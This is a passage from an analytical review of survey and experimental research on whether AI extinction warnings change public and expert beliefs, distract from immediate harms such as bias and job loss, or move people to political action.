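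A better reason to doubt the fall is that it did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. The published p-value implies that the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. This is consistent with a small distraction effect, of about 2 percent of the scale's range, but not with one as large as in the second experiment. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points.

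Unlike in the third experiment, half the participants in the second were British. Each person in the second also rated only one randomly chosen immediate harm, while people in the third rated all of them. Either difference could have affected the result.

The impact question is also hard to interpret. In the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. But they rated the impact of both about the same. Taken literally, this means they thought a threat to humanity's existence would be roughly as significant as biased software or lost jobs. Some people may have been rating how much an outcome would affect their own lives, or may not have taken the existential outcomes seriously enough to imagine them.

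These experiments are the best direct test of the distraction hypothesis, but they measure beliefs better than attention. Asking people to rate the danger of biased algorithms reminds them of it. Someone might rate that danger 8 out of 10 whenever asked, yet rarely think about it after a week of headlines about extinction. A stricter test would be to ask people an open question some days later about what worries them.

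The comparison with the control group also measures only the effect of reading extinction headlines instead of reading nothing. In a newspaper, an extinction story may replace a story about an immediate harm, such as wrongful arrests. To measure the effect of that replacement, researchers would compare the extinction group with the group that read about immediate harms.

### Articles and videos in America and the Netherlands

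Longer warnings may change beliefs more, but the research on them is weaker. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, tested news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults. These included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning, a video of Elon Musk, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

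Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each, asking the same questions before and after participants read or watched a warning. There was no control group. If a group that watched a gardening video had also raised its estimate, say from 13.5 to 16 percent, because people thought harder the second time, the warnings would account for only 4.3 points of the 6.8-point increase. Participants could also easily guess which answer the researcher hoped for.

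Georgiadis also asked participants to list events that might cause human extinction. After reading the article or watching the video, an average of 40 percent ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time, with results ranging from 26 to 64 percent depending on the material. In a reply to a reader, the group said that more than 90 percent of people had not mentioned AI at first and typically named dangers such as climate change, an asteroid or a pandemic.

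This comes closer to measuring attention, since people had to think of AI without prompting. But they had just read or watched something about AI, so most were likely to think of it. They could also name only three events, so anyone with a full list had to drop another danger to add AI. The summary doesn't cover whether they became less concerned about bias or job loss.

A more recent before-and-after survey has the same weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a Harvard talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares also wrote the survey report, with the event's moderator, Greg Kestin. People chose from seven broad bands to estimate the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median rose by one band, from 50 to 70 percent. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the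 89 people gave the same answer both times.

Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left early because the talk did not convince them, the true change was smaller than the measured one. Support for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority could not rise much, since 93 percent of the audience already agreed with this before the talk.

### AI experts and their reading

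AI experts were harder to persuade than the Harvard newcomers. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes a survey that randomly gave each expert one of four texts, three of them warnings and one an ordinary *Wired* article. Before and after reading, the 111 participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

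The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They also reacted similarly to all four texts. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants found Stuart Russell's text the most convincing.

Some experts explained in written comments why they resisted. One complained that the assigned text relied on "the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books", in which machines reach human intelligence once a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. This is a crude version of Kurzweil's argument, which also covers software, but the comment suggests that his reputation can make some experts less willing to accept a warning based on trend lines.

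Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21 percent of the experts knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Experts who knew less about such ideas were also less worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject, and the reading experiment does not suggest that a short text is enough to change minds.

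Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed took the survey, and those interested in AI risk may have been more likely to reply. The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge programme Field took part in, funded the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in its sample.

Before they read anything, 43 percent of the experts agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20 percent must have agreed with both. Price would see no contradiction, because people can overstate a risk that still deserves attention.

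### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI people say would move them to act. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a politician.

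Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were the worst or second-worst for most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth.

The researchers suggest three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives. The second resembles Kurzweil's complaint that most people expect change to be linear. All three are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

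The scores are also relative. Suppose 50 out of 100 people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 48 after reading about extinction. Jobs would still win easily in a forced choice if most of the 100 found that message slightly more compelling. A theme's score can also depend on one badly written message. Mental health scored poorly largely because people disliked a line about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore".

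Participants in this test did not sign anything, and people may not know what would make them act. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the problem with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want to build public pressure for AI regulation. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. However, the result supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on everyday harms and then pushing for laws that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

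### Concern, policy and action

A warning can make people more concerned without increasing their support for a policy, and those who do support a policy may not act on it. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines changed beliefs about what AI can do. Georgiadis found wide support for a government role in regulating AI among people whose awareness had risen, but they may have favoured it beforehand. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise. The experiment on AI and the environment also changed beliefs much more than it changed support for regulation.

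The best recent evidence on action comes from experiments on persuasion by AI chatbots, rather than on warnings of extinction. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which chatbots tried to change participants' opinions or persuade them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no sign that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. Giving people information helped to change their attitudes, but there was no evidence that it made them more likely to act.

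These experiments were not about extinction warnings, and a chatbot that argues back is very different from a newspaper article. Still, they suggest that the article that frightens readers most may not produce the most letters to politicians. A warning that barely changes average opinion could also persuade a few people to campaign full time.

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced a mass movement. A year later, there was a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, and nonprofits were suing to stop the most advanced AI development. Politicians and organisations took these actions, and a survey of ordinary readers would not have shown whether to expect them.

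### Funding, laws and newsrooms

*Nature*'s editors and Hanna and Bender were mainly worried about regulators and public debate, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot settle whether those worries were justified. A reader can rate both extinction and biased software as serious, because rating one highly does not require rating the other lower. But institutions have fixed budgets and limited time. If a parliamentary committee devotes six of its ten AI hearings to superintelligence, four remain for everything else, even if the public is as worried about discrimination as before.

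The same applies to journalism. An editor with one reporter on AI may send that reporter to a lecture on extinction instead of a court case about a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition. Readers would not rate wrongful arrests as less serious, but they might never hear about this one. The effect on overall news coverage was probably limited before 2025 because so few articles mentioned extinction, although a count of articles cannot show which stories editors would have run instead.

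Talk of extinction could also increase the total attention that AI receives. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as extinction gained prominence, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving funding. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of a California teenager's death. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Search data are a rough measure, but a subject that so few people looked up seems unlikely to have drawn the general public's attention away from others.

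A more direct test would compare grant budgets, committee hearings and reporters' assignments before and after a major warning. Researchers would also need to estimate what would have happened without the warning, which is difficult because ChatGPT was changing all three at the same time. They would then have to decide what counts as distraction, since some laws deal with both kinds of danger. For example, a government might require independent audits of AI systems after a chatbot contributes to a suicide, and the auditors could later check the same systems for signs that people were losing control of them.
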